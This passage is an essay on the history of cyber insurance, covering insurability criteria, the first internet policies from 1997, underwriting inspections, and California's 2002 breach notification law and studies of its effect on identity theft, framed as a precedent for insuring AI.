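# How cybersecurity became an insurable risk, and what that history suggests for AI

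## What makes a risk insurable, and how cybersecurity stood in the 1990s

Cyber insurance covers losses from attacks on, or failures of, computer systems and data. A policy may pay to repair damaged systems, replace income lost during an outage, or settle claims from customers whose records were stolen. Insurers began to sell policies for internet risks in the late 1990s, when computer security was voluntary for most businesses. By the early 2020s, many large firms bought cyber insurance, auditors certified their defences, and governments were starting to require reports of serious incidents. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the cyber market is insurers' dominant precedent as they decide what to do about artificial intelligence. How good a precedent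 it is depends on whether insurance made firms safer or only paid for their losses, which the evidence from cyber insurance only partly settles.

### Pooling, premiums and underwriting

An insurer collects a fixed payment, the premium, from each of many customers and pays the losses of the few who have them. Baruch Berliner, who worked at the Swiss Reinsurance Company, mentions an early example from the Talmud in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (1984), in which donkey drivers insured one another on caravan. He saw an apparent paradox in insurers having to create stability from other people's uncertainties. The law of large numbers resolves it. If losses are independent, so that one firm's loss doesn't make another's more likely, the yearly total becomes steadier relative to its size as the pool grows.

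If a thousand firms each have a 1% chance every year of losing $1 million, any one of them will probably lose nothing but could lose enough to ruin it. An insurer that covers all thousand expects ten losses a year, or $10 million in claims. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) divides a premium into the expected loss, a safety margin for bad years and wrong estimates, and the insurer's expenses. If each firm pays a premium of $16,000, $10,000 covers the expected loss and $6,000 is left for the safety margin and expenses. The insurer collects $16 million in premiums, so its expected loss ratio (claims costs divided by premiums over a period) is 62.5%. The median for US property and casualty insurance in 2018 was 62%, according to a figure from the broker Aon cited in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff).

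If losses are independent, the standard deviation of the number of losses is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, so yearly claims typically vary by about $3 million around the expected $10 million. Claims exceed premiums in roughly one year in forty. Claims would be far less predictable in a pool of a hundred firms, where the standard deviation would be about as large as the expected claims. In a pool of ten thousand, it would be about a tenth of the expected claims.

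All this assumes that the insurer knows the chance of loss is 1%. Insurers assess each applicant's risk, a process called underwriting, to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. Suppose that half the firms are careful, with a 0.5% chance of loss, and half are careless, with a 1.5% chance. The average is still 1%, but a flat premium of $16,000 is more than three times what a careful firm expects to lose. If the careful firms drop out, the insurer keeps 500 customers who cost it $15,000 each on average, and its loss ratio rises to about 94%. This problem, called adverse selection, arises because the riskiest buyers want cover most and the insurer cannot tell them from the safer ones.

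Moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss, arises after the policy is sold. Suppose a security control (a measure that lowers security risk, such as backups or a second login factor) costs $3,000 a year and cuts a firm's annual chance of a $1 million loss from 1% to 0.5%. An uninsured firm should buy it, because it reduces expected losses by $5,000 a year. A fully insured firm has no financial reason to buy it unless the insurer lowers the premium for firms that have it or refuses to cover firms that don't. A deductible, which leaves the first part of every loss with the customer, restores some of the incentive. But an insurer that cannot see which controls a firm has will struggle to reward them, and insurance may well then leave firms less safe than they would be without it.

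### When losses arrive together

Now suppose 400 of the thousand firms depend on one supplier, such as a hosting company. Each year, the supplier has a 0.5% chance of a failure that costs each of those firms $1 million. Expected yearly claims rise by only $2 million, to $12 million, and an extra $2,000 on each premium would pay for that. But a failure would cost $400 million, or 25 years of premiums at the original price. The standard deviation of yearly claims rises from about $3 million to about $28 million.

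The insurer would see little sign of the risk of a supplier failure in its own books. There is about a 95% chance that ten years would pass without one, and the loss ratio would then stay around 62.5% throughout. A competitor that ignored the risk would look just as sound and could charge less.

Insurers call this accumulation risk, the chance that one event causes losses at many insured firms at once. Insuring more firms does not remove it. If the insurer doubles its pool and the new customers use the supplier in the same proportion, premiums double and so do the losses when the supplier fails. According to Berliner, the risks in a pool need not be identical or fully independent, provided that each addition reduces the fluctuation in losses relative to premium income. So an insurer could seek out customers who rely on different suppliers. In *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, Majuca, Yurcik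 and Kesan considered spreading cover across different hardware, software and sizes of organisation, but left open whether anyone can divide risk this way on a network that connects everything.

The usual remedy is reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover part of their own losses. Cutler and Zeckhauser's *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms* describes it as a way for insurers to pass on concentrated risks. How much it helps depends on the contract. In quota share reinsurance, as Woods and Wolff define it, the insurer and reinsurer split premiums and losses in a fixed proportion. With an even split, the insurer in the example would owe $200 million and collect $8 million a year in premiums, so the loss would still equal 25 years of premiums. In excess of loss reinsurance, the reinsurer pays all losses above an agreed level. If that level were $20 million, the insurer would pay $20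 million and the reinsurer $380 million.

A reinsurer can carry such a sum if the rest of its business is unconnected to the event, and Berliner noted that reinsurers often spread their business across national borders to find independent risks. This works well for storms and earthquakes, but less well for a fault in software that firms use in every country.

### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Berliner drew these considerations together in a book on the limits of insurability. The nine criteria, which insurers still apply to new risks, fall into actuarial, market and societal groups. In the summary by Biener and colleagues, they come to this:

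| Group | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness of loss | Losses are independent and predictable |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | The worst single event does not threaten the insurer's solvency |
| Actuarial | Average loss per event | The typical loss is moderate |
| Actuarial | Loss exposure | Enough losses occur each year |
| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection are not excessive |
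| Market | Insurance premium | The price covers the insurer's costs and buyers can afford it |
| Market | Cover limits | Buyers accept the cap on what the policy pays |
| Societal | Public policy | Cover fits society's values and gives no incentive to crime |
| Societal | Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover |

Words like "moderate" and "excessive" leave a lot to judgement, and insurers may still cover a risk that does poorly on several criteria. The table is most useful for identifying what makes a risk hard to insure. Biener and colleagues used it that way for cyber risk, analysing 994 cyber losses from a database of 22,075 operational losses from 1971 to 2009. They found that the main problems were interrelated losses, scarce data and information asymmetry. About 17% of the cyber losses were linked to a loss at another firm.

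They were less worried about the maximum possible loss, which they thought manageable, partly because insurers cap what each policy pays. The supplier example suggests they were too optimistic, since no firm in it can claim more than $1 million and the event still costs $400 million. The example also makes pooling look easier than it is by giving every firm the same loss. In their database, the median cyber loss was $1.9 million and the mean was $40.5 million, so a few enormous cases made up most of the total. A pool needs many more firms before losses that uneven average out.

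### Computer security in the mid-1990s

In 1995, it would have been hard to get past the first line of Berliner's table for computer risks, because hardly anyone had figures on them. The best early account of why is *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of a 1991 National Academies report by a US expert committee. The committee wrote that after about a decade of documented computer mishaps, the validated evidence was still "minuscule" compared with the records on fire, embezzlement and theft. It thought the available information was seriously incomplete because victims kept quiet. Insurers told the committee that some victims would rather forgo a payout than make their experience public.

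No general law required organisations to disclose attacks. *Testimony of Richard G. Power* (Power, 1996), given to a US Senate subcommittee in June 1996, presented a survey that the Computer Security Institute, an association of security professionals, had run with the FBI. About 42% of respondents had experienced unauthorised use of their systems in the past year. Fewer than 17% of those who suffered intrusions had reported them to law enforcement, and over 70% gave fear of bad publicity as the main reason for not reporting. More than half of respondents had no written policy for dealing with a network intrusion, and over a fifth did not know whether they had been attacked.

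Even these numbers rest on little evidence. The Computer Security Institute's *Computer Crime and Security Survey* (2000) reports that the 1996 survey drew 428 replies to 4,971 questionnaires, a response rate of 8.6%. Security professionals who answer such a survey are unlikely to be typical, though it is hard to say in which direction they differ. The evidence on costs was even weaker. In the Computer Security Institute's *CSI/FBI Computer Crime and Security Survey* (1997), 75% of participants reported financial losses, but only 59% of those could put a figure on them. That leaves about 250 anonymous organisations as a basis for estimating what computer crime cost American business.

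Even good records from a few years earlier would have been a doubtful guide for an underwriter, because internet use was growing so fast. *Security in Cyberspace* (1996), by the staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, put the number of internet users at 58 million, up from one million four years before.

Existing insurance was poorly suited to computer losses. Majuca and colleagues recount that insurers had written their standard business policies for fire, flood and similar perils, so firms with computer losses had to argue that data was "tangible" property. Courts disagreed on the question. In 1991 a Minnesota appeals court ruled that a computer tape and the data on it were tangible property, while in 1994 a federal appeals court ruled that the loss of use of a design was not a loss of tangible property. Specialised computer crime cover had existed since the late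 1970s, but it extended bank crime insurance to electronic banking and dealt mainly with outsiders who got physical access to the machines. During the 1980s some insurers added limited cover for tampering and extortion by outside intruders.

The underwriting that the National Academies committee described also focused on physical protection. Underwriters gave credit for good door locks, round-the-clock guards and sprinklers, as well as for off-site backups. A firm might get cover for restoring a database from a copy, though not for rebuilding it from scratch. Insurers told the committee that before they could insure anything they needed, among other things, a provable loss, its value in money, the date it happened and someone responsible. If someone copied a firm's customer list, the firm might not be able to establish any of these.

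Firms chose their own security measures. The most developed guidance came from Britain, where a group of large companies including BT, Shell, Unilever and Marks and Spencer worked on a practical guide in the early 1990s, according to *Information Security* (2002) from the British Standards Institution (BSI). The guide was published as a code of practice in 1993 and became a British Standard, BS 7799, in February 1995, but it was voluntary. According to Hansard (1993), the record of the UK Parliament, a trade minister called the code a "practical guide" and said that a supplier's adoption of it would be evidence "that security is taken seriously". The government applied little pressure beyond that. *Information Security Standards*, by Ezingeard and Birchall, cites a 1996 survey of 1,452 British organisations in which very few had adopted the standard or meant to, despite wide publicity. In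 1995 customers also had to rely on a firm's own word that it followed the code, because the specification that assessors needed to certify firms came later.

### Frameworks, audits, incident reporting and insurance

BS 7799 is an early security framework, an organised list of security aims and practices against which a firm can measure itself. Frameworks, audits, incident reporting and insurance are the four strands in the history of cyber risk, and each depends on the others. A framework gives auditors practices to check and insurers questions for the application form. An audit gives the insurer evidence that the controls on the form exist, which directly addresses adverse selection and partly addresses moral hazard. Incident reports supply the frequencies and costs that an insurer needs to calculate a premium, and they show the writers of frameworks which practices would have prevented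 real losses. Insurance adds a financial incentive, since a firm that can ignore a voluntary code may respond to a discount or a refusal of cover.

Fire is the standard example of the four working together. Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and American states and towns routinely adopt the model codes that it and a similar body write. Insurers then grade how strictly each community enforces the codes and set prices by those grades, as CSIS describes. But security controls are harder to check from outside than sprinklers are, and they are less likely to keep working from one year to the next because attackers adapt to them. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports that most insurers still struggle to assess cyber risk accurately, partly because they can see so little of their clients' internal security.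 The report comes from the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies, so the association has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

In the mid-1990s the framework existed but few firms used it. The insurers who spoke to the National Academies committee wanted a more forceful security standard, aligned with accounting standards, which would get the attention of directors who answer to shareholders. The shortage of data was harder for insurers to fix themselves, because an insurer learns about losses from its own customers' claims, and insurers had few customers for this kind of cover. Biener and colleagues point out that governments, unlike insurers, can require firms to report losses. The first insurers to sell internet policies, starting in 1997, did so without this data.

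## The first cyber insurance policies, 1997 to 2006

The 1997 policy began with an online bank that could not find cover. Security First Network Bank, in Georgia, had no branches and dealt with customers over the internet. In 1995 it presented its plans to federal bank regulators at a fraud conference in Atlanta. According to Kurtis Suhs, who later worked for the bank's insurance broker, the regulators worried about hacking and fraud, and recommended insurance. But bank insurers considered these technology risks, and technology insurers considered them banking risks.

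The broker, Steven Haase, shopped around and found that nobody wanted the business, partly because there was no good method for preventing losses. Haase told the rest of the story to Wells (2018), in *What Agent Who Wrote First Cyber Policy Thinks About Cyber Insurance Now*. A friend who ran a division of the insurer AIG had orders to create a product that year and offered to make Haase's. They launched the Internet Security Liability policy on 15 April 1997 at a risk managers' convention in Honolulu, with a party for about 20 people. Haase thought others with the same idea were about two years behind.

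Majuca and colleagues date the earliest policies to 1998 instead, when technology companies began to offer cover alongside their own services. Their list shows how quickly the amounts grew:

| Year | Sellers | What they offered | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | International Computer Security Association | A warranty on its own security service | $20,000 per incident, $250,000 a year |
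| 1998 | Cigna, Cisco and NetSolve | Hacker damage and lost business, for clients who also bought assessment and monitoring | $10 million |
| 1998 | IBM and Sedgwick | A joint offer by a technology company and an insurance firm | $5–15 million |
| 2000 | Counterpane and Lloyd's of London | The client's own losses | $1–10 million |
| 2000 | AIG | The client's own losses and claims by others | $25 million |

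Judging by its name, the 1997 policy covered liability, meaning claims that other people bring against the policyholder. Insurers call this third-party cover, while first-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses. Suhs recalls that the initial standalone policies had both. The first-party cover paid for data restoration, lost business and extortion, and the third-party cover paid for claims over security failures, privacy violations and copyright or trademark infringement. Most of the products that Majuca and colleagues traced covered only first-party losses.

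The early policies also didn't cover hardware ruined by malware, money lost to fraudulent emails or outages caused by a firm's own mistakes. Insurers added cover for these losses later. Most insurers also avoided covering physical damage from hacking because they had almost no data on what it would cost, The Royal Gazette reported. Majuca and colleagues compared three policies from 2002 to 2005. All three excluded electricity and telecommunications failures, which could have hit many customers at once. This exclusion protected insurers from a regional blackout, but not from a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next. Three of the most serious worms to date appeared between July and October 2001.

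### Three ideas of what would cause claims

The insurers had no common view of what they were insuring against. Woods and Wolff describe three rival ideas. Leib Dodell at Chubb expected media liability, since any firm with a website had become a publisher and could be sued as one. Ty Sagalow at AIG wanted to cover income lost in a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a website with traffic until it stops working. At the broker Marsh, Emily Freeman and colleagues designed a product for downtime from hacking, fraud and viruses, with some protection against liability and privacy losses.

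Sagalow's idea looked well timed. AIG announced its e-commerce policies in January 2000, and the next month attackers cut off access to five of the ten most popular websites. Performance also fell by 60% at 40 other sites that nobody had attacked.

Even so, the main source of claims from about 2007 to 2017 was stolen personal data and the lawsuits that followed, not denial-of-service attacks. Of the three designs, only Marsh's mentioned privacy, and only as a secondary item. From 2018 the largest losses came from ransomware, which locks a firm's files until it pays and often stops the firm from working in the meantime. Woods and Wolff conclude that neither Chubb's vision nor AIG's came to pass. This seems a little harsh on AIG, which correctly predicted the kind of loss, though not the attack that would cause it. Bob Parisi, who has worked in cyber insurance since the late 1990s, makes a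 similar point to Schein, in *The Origins of Cyber Insurance with Pioneer Bob Parisi*: "The biggest problem has always been the dependence upon technology."

Marsh's mix of coverage held up best, mainly because it included several kinds of loss. Chubb and AIG guessed wrong but kept their place in the market, with 16% and 11.5% of US cyber premiums in 2018.

### Pricing an attack like a fire

AIG still had to price insurance for an event with almost no history. In the podcast interview *Ty Sagalow on the Making of Lemonade*, Sagalow told David Wright that the team assumed a client could prove its lost income in the same way as after a fire. To estimate how long an attack would last and how often one would happen, they asked chief technology officers and chief information officers how it would compare with a fire. Sagalow called the result "a complete guess based upon some input".

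Suppose a retailer earns $200,000 a day from its website, and its technology officer thinks an attack would close the site for two days once every twenty years. The expected loss is $400,000 divided by twenty, or $20,000 a year. If attacks actually last four days and come once every ten years, the expected loss is $80,000 a year. A premium based on the officer's estimates would be too low by a factor of four, even though each estimate was off by only a factor of two.

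AIG could tolerate errors like this because it planned to watch its losses and adjust. It sold the policy as surplus lines business, which gives US insurers more freedom to change wording and prices than an admitted policy, for which they file both with state regulators. Woods and Wolff end the experimental period in 2007, the date of the earliest admitted cyber policy they could find evidence of.

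Sagalow said AIG reached $100 million in sales at an 11% loss ratio, but he did not say over what period. The slides for *Cyber-Insurance Revisited*, a 2005 workshop paper by Rainer Bohme, put total market revenue at $60–120 million in 2002 and AIG's share at 70%. That would give AIG $42–84 million for the year, so the $100 million is probably either a total for several years or the figure for a later year.

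If AIG was aiming for the usual loss ratio of around 60%, it overestimated claims by a factor of more than five. The error favored AIG, but the low claims are weak evidence that its method worked. Claims may have been low because AIG's customers were unusually careful, or because attackers had not yet found a good way to profit from them. Or the main danger may have been an accumulation loss, in which one event hits many customers at once, and none had happened yet.

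Good data would not have guaranteed a successful product either. Sagalow had earlier designed insurance to cover traders at a Chicago commodity exchange when they misread each other's hand signals. The exchange had years of records, and an actuary calculated a sound price. The biggest traders said in a focus group that they would buy the insurance, but AIG sold no policies.

### Inspections and discounts

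Some early insurers tried to make up for the missing data by examining each customer closely. Haase's agency, later called INSUREtrust, borrowed its method from fire insurance for well-protected commercial buildings. In that business, engineers inspect the property, tell the owner what to install and return periodically to check. INSUREtrust hired security professionals, some from the US Air Force, to probe an applicant's network from outside. Suhs recalls that the applicant had to fix any serious weakness before cover began and any medium one within 30 days of the start date.

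AIG gave a 25% discount to customers whose security the National Computer Security Association had audited and certified. Hiscox assessed both the applicant and its internet service provider. Majuca and colleagues describe application forms that had about 250 questions and required applicants to attach their written security policy, the results of any intrusion tests and their IT director's CV. Woods and Wolff cite an insurer's estimate from 2000 that the best-performing insurance companies spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on helping clients prevent losses.

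The inspections are the clearest case in the early market of insurance making firms safer, since some applicants had to repair their networks to get a policy. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because low claims among inspected firms could mean that the repairs worked or that only careful firms put up with the inspection.

A security assessment cost about the same whether the premium was large or small. Majuca and colleagues put the price of a full assessment at $20,000 to $25,000, and premiums at $5,000 to $60,000 per $1 million of cover. If an insurer spends 30 cents of each premium dollar on prevention, it needs a premium of about $67,000 to pay for a $20,000 assessment in one year. A small firm that pays $5,000 contributes only $1,500. Asking the customer to pay for the assessment in return for a 25% discount doesn't help much, because the customer recovers $20,000 within a year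 only if the premium is at least $80,000.

Even the average customer was probably too small to justify an assessment. Bohme's slides list about 2,500 contracts alongside the revenue figure for 2002. If both numbers describe the whole market, the average premium was between $24,000 and $48,000. An insurer could spread the cost of one assessment over several years, but networks change too quickly for an old assessment to be of much use.

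So insurers looked for cheaper methods. One developed an online questionnaire. AIG adopted three levels of scrutiny, starting with an online application, then a remote evaluation and finally a physical assessment. Competition also discouraged strict checks, since applicants could go to a more lenient insurer. By 2015, Suhs writes, there were more than 50 cyber insurers, application forms had shrunk to two or three pages, and insurers no longer required an outside scan of the network. *Cyber Insurance and Cybersecurity Policy* (Talesh, 2022), a review of Josephine Wolff's history of the market, lists the failure to scale up rigorous audits among the main reasons insurers did little to reduce cyber risk.

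### Schneier's forecast and the economists' case

In February 2001, the security expert Bruce Schneier published *The Insurance Takeover*, which predicted that the insurance industry would eventually "subsume" the computer security industry. He argued that businesses install burglar alarms to get a discount on their insurance, and that they would come to choose firewalls and operating systems for the same reason. First, every business would buy network insurance, because going without would look reckless and invite lawsuits. Insurers would then set premiums according to the products each firm used. Once finance directors saw that replacing Windows with a secure version of Linux would halve their premiums, vendors with poor security would start to lose sales.

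At least one underwriter, J.S. Wurzler Underwriting, moved in this direction almost immediately. Majuca and colleagues cite a 2001 trade press article about the firm, headlined "Hack Insurer Adds Microsoft Surcharge".

Schneier answered the objection that nobody could calculate the premiums by saying that insurers already covered satellite launches and the palate of a wine critic, so hacking would be "a snap". He was right that insurers could set a price, and AIG had just done so with hardly any data. But his forecast required insurers to do much more than set a price for the average firm. To reward the better of two firewalls, an insurer has to know how much each one reduces losses. If one in fifty of those 2,500 contracts led to a claim each year, the whole industry would have had only 50 claims a year from which to compare every brand of firewall, operating system and monitoring service.

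Schneier also had a commercial interest in the idea, because he had founded Counterpane, the security company that teamed up with Lloyd's in 2000. *Insurance and the Computer Industry* (2001), the March version of the essay, gives a managed security monitoring service as one example of something that would lower a firm's premium. But several economists reached much the same conclusion.

They argued that an insurer can overcome moral hazard if it observes a firm's precautions and lowers the premium to match. Insurance can then even increase spending on protection, as Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker had argued for insurance in general in 1972. Bohme adds in his slides that premiums would put a monetary value on good security, which would give vendors a reason to develop it.

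Majuca and colleagues concluded that cyber insurance was already making the internet safer. Their evidence was mainly application forms and policy wording, which show what insurers asked for. The policies they studied required customers to keep their security at least as good as it was when coverage began, and excluded losses that followed from a failure to make backups. Such terms give a firm a reason to take care if it reads them and expects the insurer to enforce them, but otherwise they mostly reduce what the insurer pays.

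Other researchers doubted whether the market would form at all. Bohme (2005) argued that the structure of the IT industry might prevent it, because accumulation risk is hard to avoid if most firms run the same few programs. Bohme and Schwartz (2010), in *Modeling Cyber-Insurance*, added that each firm's security depends on the security of others, which weakens the incentive to invest even when the premium is fair.

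Talesh's *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025), based on interviews, observation and industry documents, judges the forecast unfavourably. It accepts that insurers have become regulators of a sort but finds their risk management services "largely symbolic".

### Why sales fell short

Schneier's first step, that every business would buy a policy, also fell far behind the expected schedule. Armstrong's *A risky business insurance in cyberspace* reports that in the early 2000s the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, estimated the market at $100–200 million and predicted $2.5 billion a year by 2005. eWeek's *Insuring Security* quoted a more cautious analyst, Vincent Oliva of the research firm Gartner, who expected about $1 billion. Talesh reports that US premiums grew by half between 2016 and 2019, to $3.1 billion. Premiums in 2016 were therefore about $2.1 billion, still below the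 institute's forecast eleven years after its target date.

Oliva said companies were put off because they thought the policies were expensive. AIG's loss ratio suggests they were right, since customers as a group got back 11 cents in claims for every dollar they paid. Some of the remaining money paid for inspections and advice, and a firm that an attack could ruin might reasonably pay well above its expected loss. But a finance director whose company had never had a serious attack would have struggled to justify the premium, and the insurer had no loss data to persuade them.

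Many managers also believed that their ordinary business policies already covered them, as Toregas and Zahn (2014) note in *Insurance for Cyber Attacks*. Insurers were removing that cover, which should have sent customers to the new policies, but these were hard to understand. Haase told Wells that it was "the most confusing coverage ever" and regretted helping to coin the term "cyber liability", since the policies also cover paper files and a firm's own losses. Toregas and Zahn list many other obstacles, including gaps in cover, a lack of reinsurance and uncertainty about who was legally liable for an attack.

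Liability probably mattered most, because it determines whether a firm has much to insure. A company that lost its customers' data in 2000 could often keep quiet, and customers who never heard about the theft could not sue. Schneier came to stress liability too. According to IT World Canada, he told a security conference in 2002 that companies would not deal with security properly until the law held them liable for their software and for the use of their systems. Later that year California passed a law requiring companies to tell people when their data had been exposed.

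## California's data breach notification law of 2002

A break-in at the state's own computers prompted the law. In early April 2002 an intruder got into a server at the Stephen P. Teale Data Center, which held names, social security numbers and payroll details for all 265,000 California state employees. Skinner (2003), in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*, recounts that staff found the intrusion on 7 May, during routine maintenance, and that employees heard about it on 21 May. A law enforcement task force caused part of the delay by telling the centre to say nothing while the task force investigated. The server was outside the centre's firewall, and staff had installed a security patch that would have stopped the attack only on the other payroll server.

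The victims included state legislators, as the law firm Littler told employers the next year. State Senator Steve Peace held a hearing in June and rewrote an existing bill, SB 1386, to deal with the problem. Joe Simitian, who carried a related bill in the state assembly, later attributed the law's passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures". According to Perkins Coie's *Security Breach Notification Chart* (2014), SB 1386 became law on 25 September 2002 and took effect on 1 July 2003.

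The law applies to state agencies, and to businesses and individuals that do business in California and hold personal information on computers. They must tell California residents when an unauthorised person has acquired their data, or when there is good reason to believe one has. Personal information means a name together with a social security number, a driver's licence or state identity card number, or an account or card number with the code that gives access to it. Notice must go out "without unreasonable delay", though a firm may first work out the extent of the breach and repair its systems, and the police can ask it to wait. If individual notices would cost more than $250,000, the firm can use cheaper methods such as media announcements.

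SB 1386 set no security standard. The security control it encouraged most directly was encryption, because firms did not have to send notices about encrypted data. The law also did little to build a public record of breaches. According to EPIC's *California Passes Updated Data Breach Legislation* (2011), the original law did not say what a notice should contain, and a 2011 amendment added required contents and a duty to inform the state attorney general. Until that amendment took effect in January 2012, eight and a half years after the original law did, a firm could comply without telling any state official.

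### From one state to fifty

The duty to notify depends on where the affected person lives. An Oregon retailer that loses Californians' records has to notify them, so the law reached companies across the country as soon as it took effect. Skinner cites a prediction that it could become a de facto national policy without action by Congress.

Other states were slow to copy California's law, then did so quickly. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in a preprint of *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, found that it was the only such law in force until 2005. Eight states joined California that year and 19 more in 2006, bringing the total to 28. The total reached 36 by the end of 2007, and by the end of 2009 only Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi, New Mexico and South Dakota had no law. All five later passed one, according to Recording Law's *California Data Breach Notification Laws*.

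The laws differed in ways that mattered to a firm with customers in many states. At least 25 of the first 45 required notice whenever an outsider had probably acquired the data, while others required it only if harm to consumers was likely. Where states set a maximum civil penalty, it ranged from $10,000 in Arizona to $500,000 in Florida. These sums were small for a large company, and most of the financial pressure came from elsewhere.

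### From disclosure to lawsuits to insurance

People who receive a breach notice learn which organisation lost their data, and so whom they could sue. SB 1386 allowed residents to sue if a failure to notify them caused harm. A firm that did notify them could still face claims that it had been negligent with their data. Banks also had claims, because they often had to replace stolen cards and refund fraudulent charges. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, write that the notification laws "opened the floodgates" for people to learn of thefts and sue over them.

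They cite a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm that surveys companies about breaches, to show what this cost. The average breached firm spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detection and forensic investigation, and $170,000 on notification. The notices the laws required cost less than a sixth as much as the legal consequences. The legal figure is probably too high, since Ponemon's reports from that period grouped lawyers' fees with other costs after a breach, such as help desks and credit monitoring. But even half that figure would be about three times the cost of notification.

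The lawsuits solved a problem insurers had faced since the early 1990s. They had told the National Academies committee that they needed a loss that could be proved, valued in money, dated and attributed to someone. Under a notification law, the firm's letter established that there had been a breach, roughly when it happened and whose systems had failed. Legal bills and settlements then showed how much it had cost. An underwriter could also roughly estimate the possible loss from the number of people whose records a firm held, which the firm could usually supply.

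The policies changed to match. Woods and Wolff report that those insurers filed with state regulators from 2007 typically covered regulatory penalties, legal defence, settlements and the cost of notification, while only some covered lost business or extortion. Large companies feared class actions most, and wanted $50 million or more of cover. Few insurers would risk that much on one customer, so several shared it in a "tower", in which one insurer might pay the first $10 million above the deductible, another the next $15 million and so on. Even with a tower, the retailer Target could assemble only $100 million of cover before its 2013 breach.

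The notification laws were only one reason for this growth. Insurers had sold some privacy cover since the late 1990s, and criminals were stealing far more card data by 2007 than in 2002. Banks would have noticed some of the fraud anyway. But without the notification letters, most individuals would not have known which company to blame, and class actions probably could not have become the main source of claims.

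The lawsuits may not have made firms safer. A firm that expects to pay $2 million after a breach has a reason to prevent one, but insurance weakens that reason unless premiums reward better security. Schwarcz and Wolff find that most insurers instead set prices by revenue and industry. The liability that gave insurers a product could therefore have done little for security, beyond the incentive firms still had to avoid deductibles and damage to their reputations.

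### Did the laws reduce identity theft?

Comparing the number of breaches before and after each law doesn't show whether the law worked. Firms disclose more breaches once they have to, so a successful law can make breaches appear to rise. Romanosky and colleagues looked at identity theft instead, in which criminals use someone's personal details to spend money or open accounts in that person's name. Notification could reduce identity theft by prompting people who received a letter to freeze their credit or close accounts, and by prompting firms to improve their security to avoid having to send letters.

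Their data came from complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The national totals are not much help:

| Year | States with a law in force by year end | Identity theft reports per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0 | 53.7 |
| 2003 | 1 | 71.5 |
| 2004 | 1 | 81.7 |
| 2005 | 9 | 83.9 |
| 2006 | 28 | 80.1 |
| 2007 | 36 | 83.3 |
| 2008 | 42 | 98.8 |
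| 2009 | 45 | 86.8 |

Reports rose fastest before most states had laws, but they also peaked when 42 states had them. The researchers therefore compared states with each other. If, for example, reports rose by 10% in a state that adopted a law and by 16% over the same period in states that had not yet done so, the researchers would attribute a reduction of about six percentage points to the law. This method removes the effects of permanent differences between states and of national changes that affect all states equally. The researchers used half-yearly data from 50 states over eight years, which gave 800 observations, and adjusted for differences in income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud and related credit laws.

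The preprint put the average reduction at 5.7% (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%), and the version that Romanosky and colleagues (2011) published put it at 6.1%. An early draft used data only up to 2007. HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008) quotes that draft's finding of "no statistically significant effect", and Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, gives its estimate as 2%. The later data covered two more years and nine more states with laws, which may well explain the difference, but an estimate that triples between drafts is not very solid. The preprint also shows a weaker result, a reduction of about 4% that was only marginally significant, when the outcome is the number of reports per 100,000 people rather than its percentage change.

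The 6% fall was in all reported identity theft, including cases that began with a stolen wallet, although the abstract describes it as a fall in identity theft caused by data breaches. Where researchers could trace the source, roughly a quarter to a third of cases came from firms. If the laws affected only those cases, a 5.7% fall in the total means that thefts from firms fell by about a fifth. That would be a large effect for laws that mostly made companies send letters, and perhaps an implausible one given how few people acted on them. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring. In an FTC survey, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters.

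Other findings make it hard to say how the laws worked, if they did. Stricter laws did no better than weak ones. The effect was around 3% about a year after adoption, but was not statistically significant at six or eighteen months. If firms had made lasting improvements to their security, the effect should have persisted or grown. The researchers suggest that consumers may have been more careful for a while and then stopped paying attention to the notices.

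Firms may not have had much reason to improve either. ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees, but it survived and later became a takeover target. TJX, a retailer that lost more than 47 million customer records, reported costs of $178 million, yet its quarterly profit was up 47% a year later. An earlier study by Acquisti and others found that a firm's share price fell by 0.6% on the day it disclosed a privacy breach, and that the fall was short-lived.

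The comparison could understate the benefit of a law in two ways. Victims report only a small share of identity theft to the FTC, which received about 248,000 reports in 2005, when a survey estimated 8.9 million victims. A new law might prompt more victims to report, which would hide some of its benefit. The researchers tried to correct for this by counting newspaper mentions of identity theft, and the result held up. A national company might also improve its security everywhere because of one state's law, which would benefit states without laws too. The researchers looked for such a national effect and found none that was statistically significant.

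Fred Cate, a critic of the laws, argued that notices were either too little or unnecessary. If breaches do serious harm, a letter just passes the problem on to the victim, and if they don't, the letter wastes money. But a cheap warning can still let someone close an account in time. A better criticism is that averaging the effects of all the laws may hide the provisions that work. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, objects that legal scholars have generally treated the laws as doing one thing, informing consumers, when they also differ in who must tell regulators and who can sue. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still calls the question of their effectiveness "far from settled". The evidence supports a modest reduction in identity theft, but it doesn't show that firms became more secure.

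### Lawyers first

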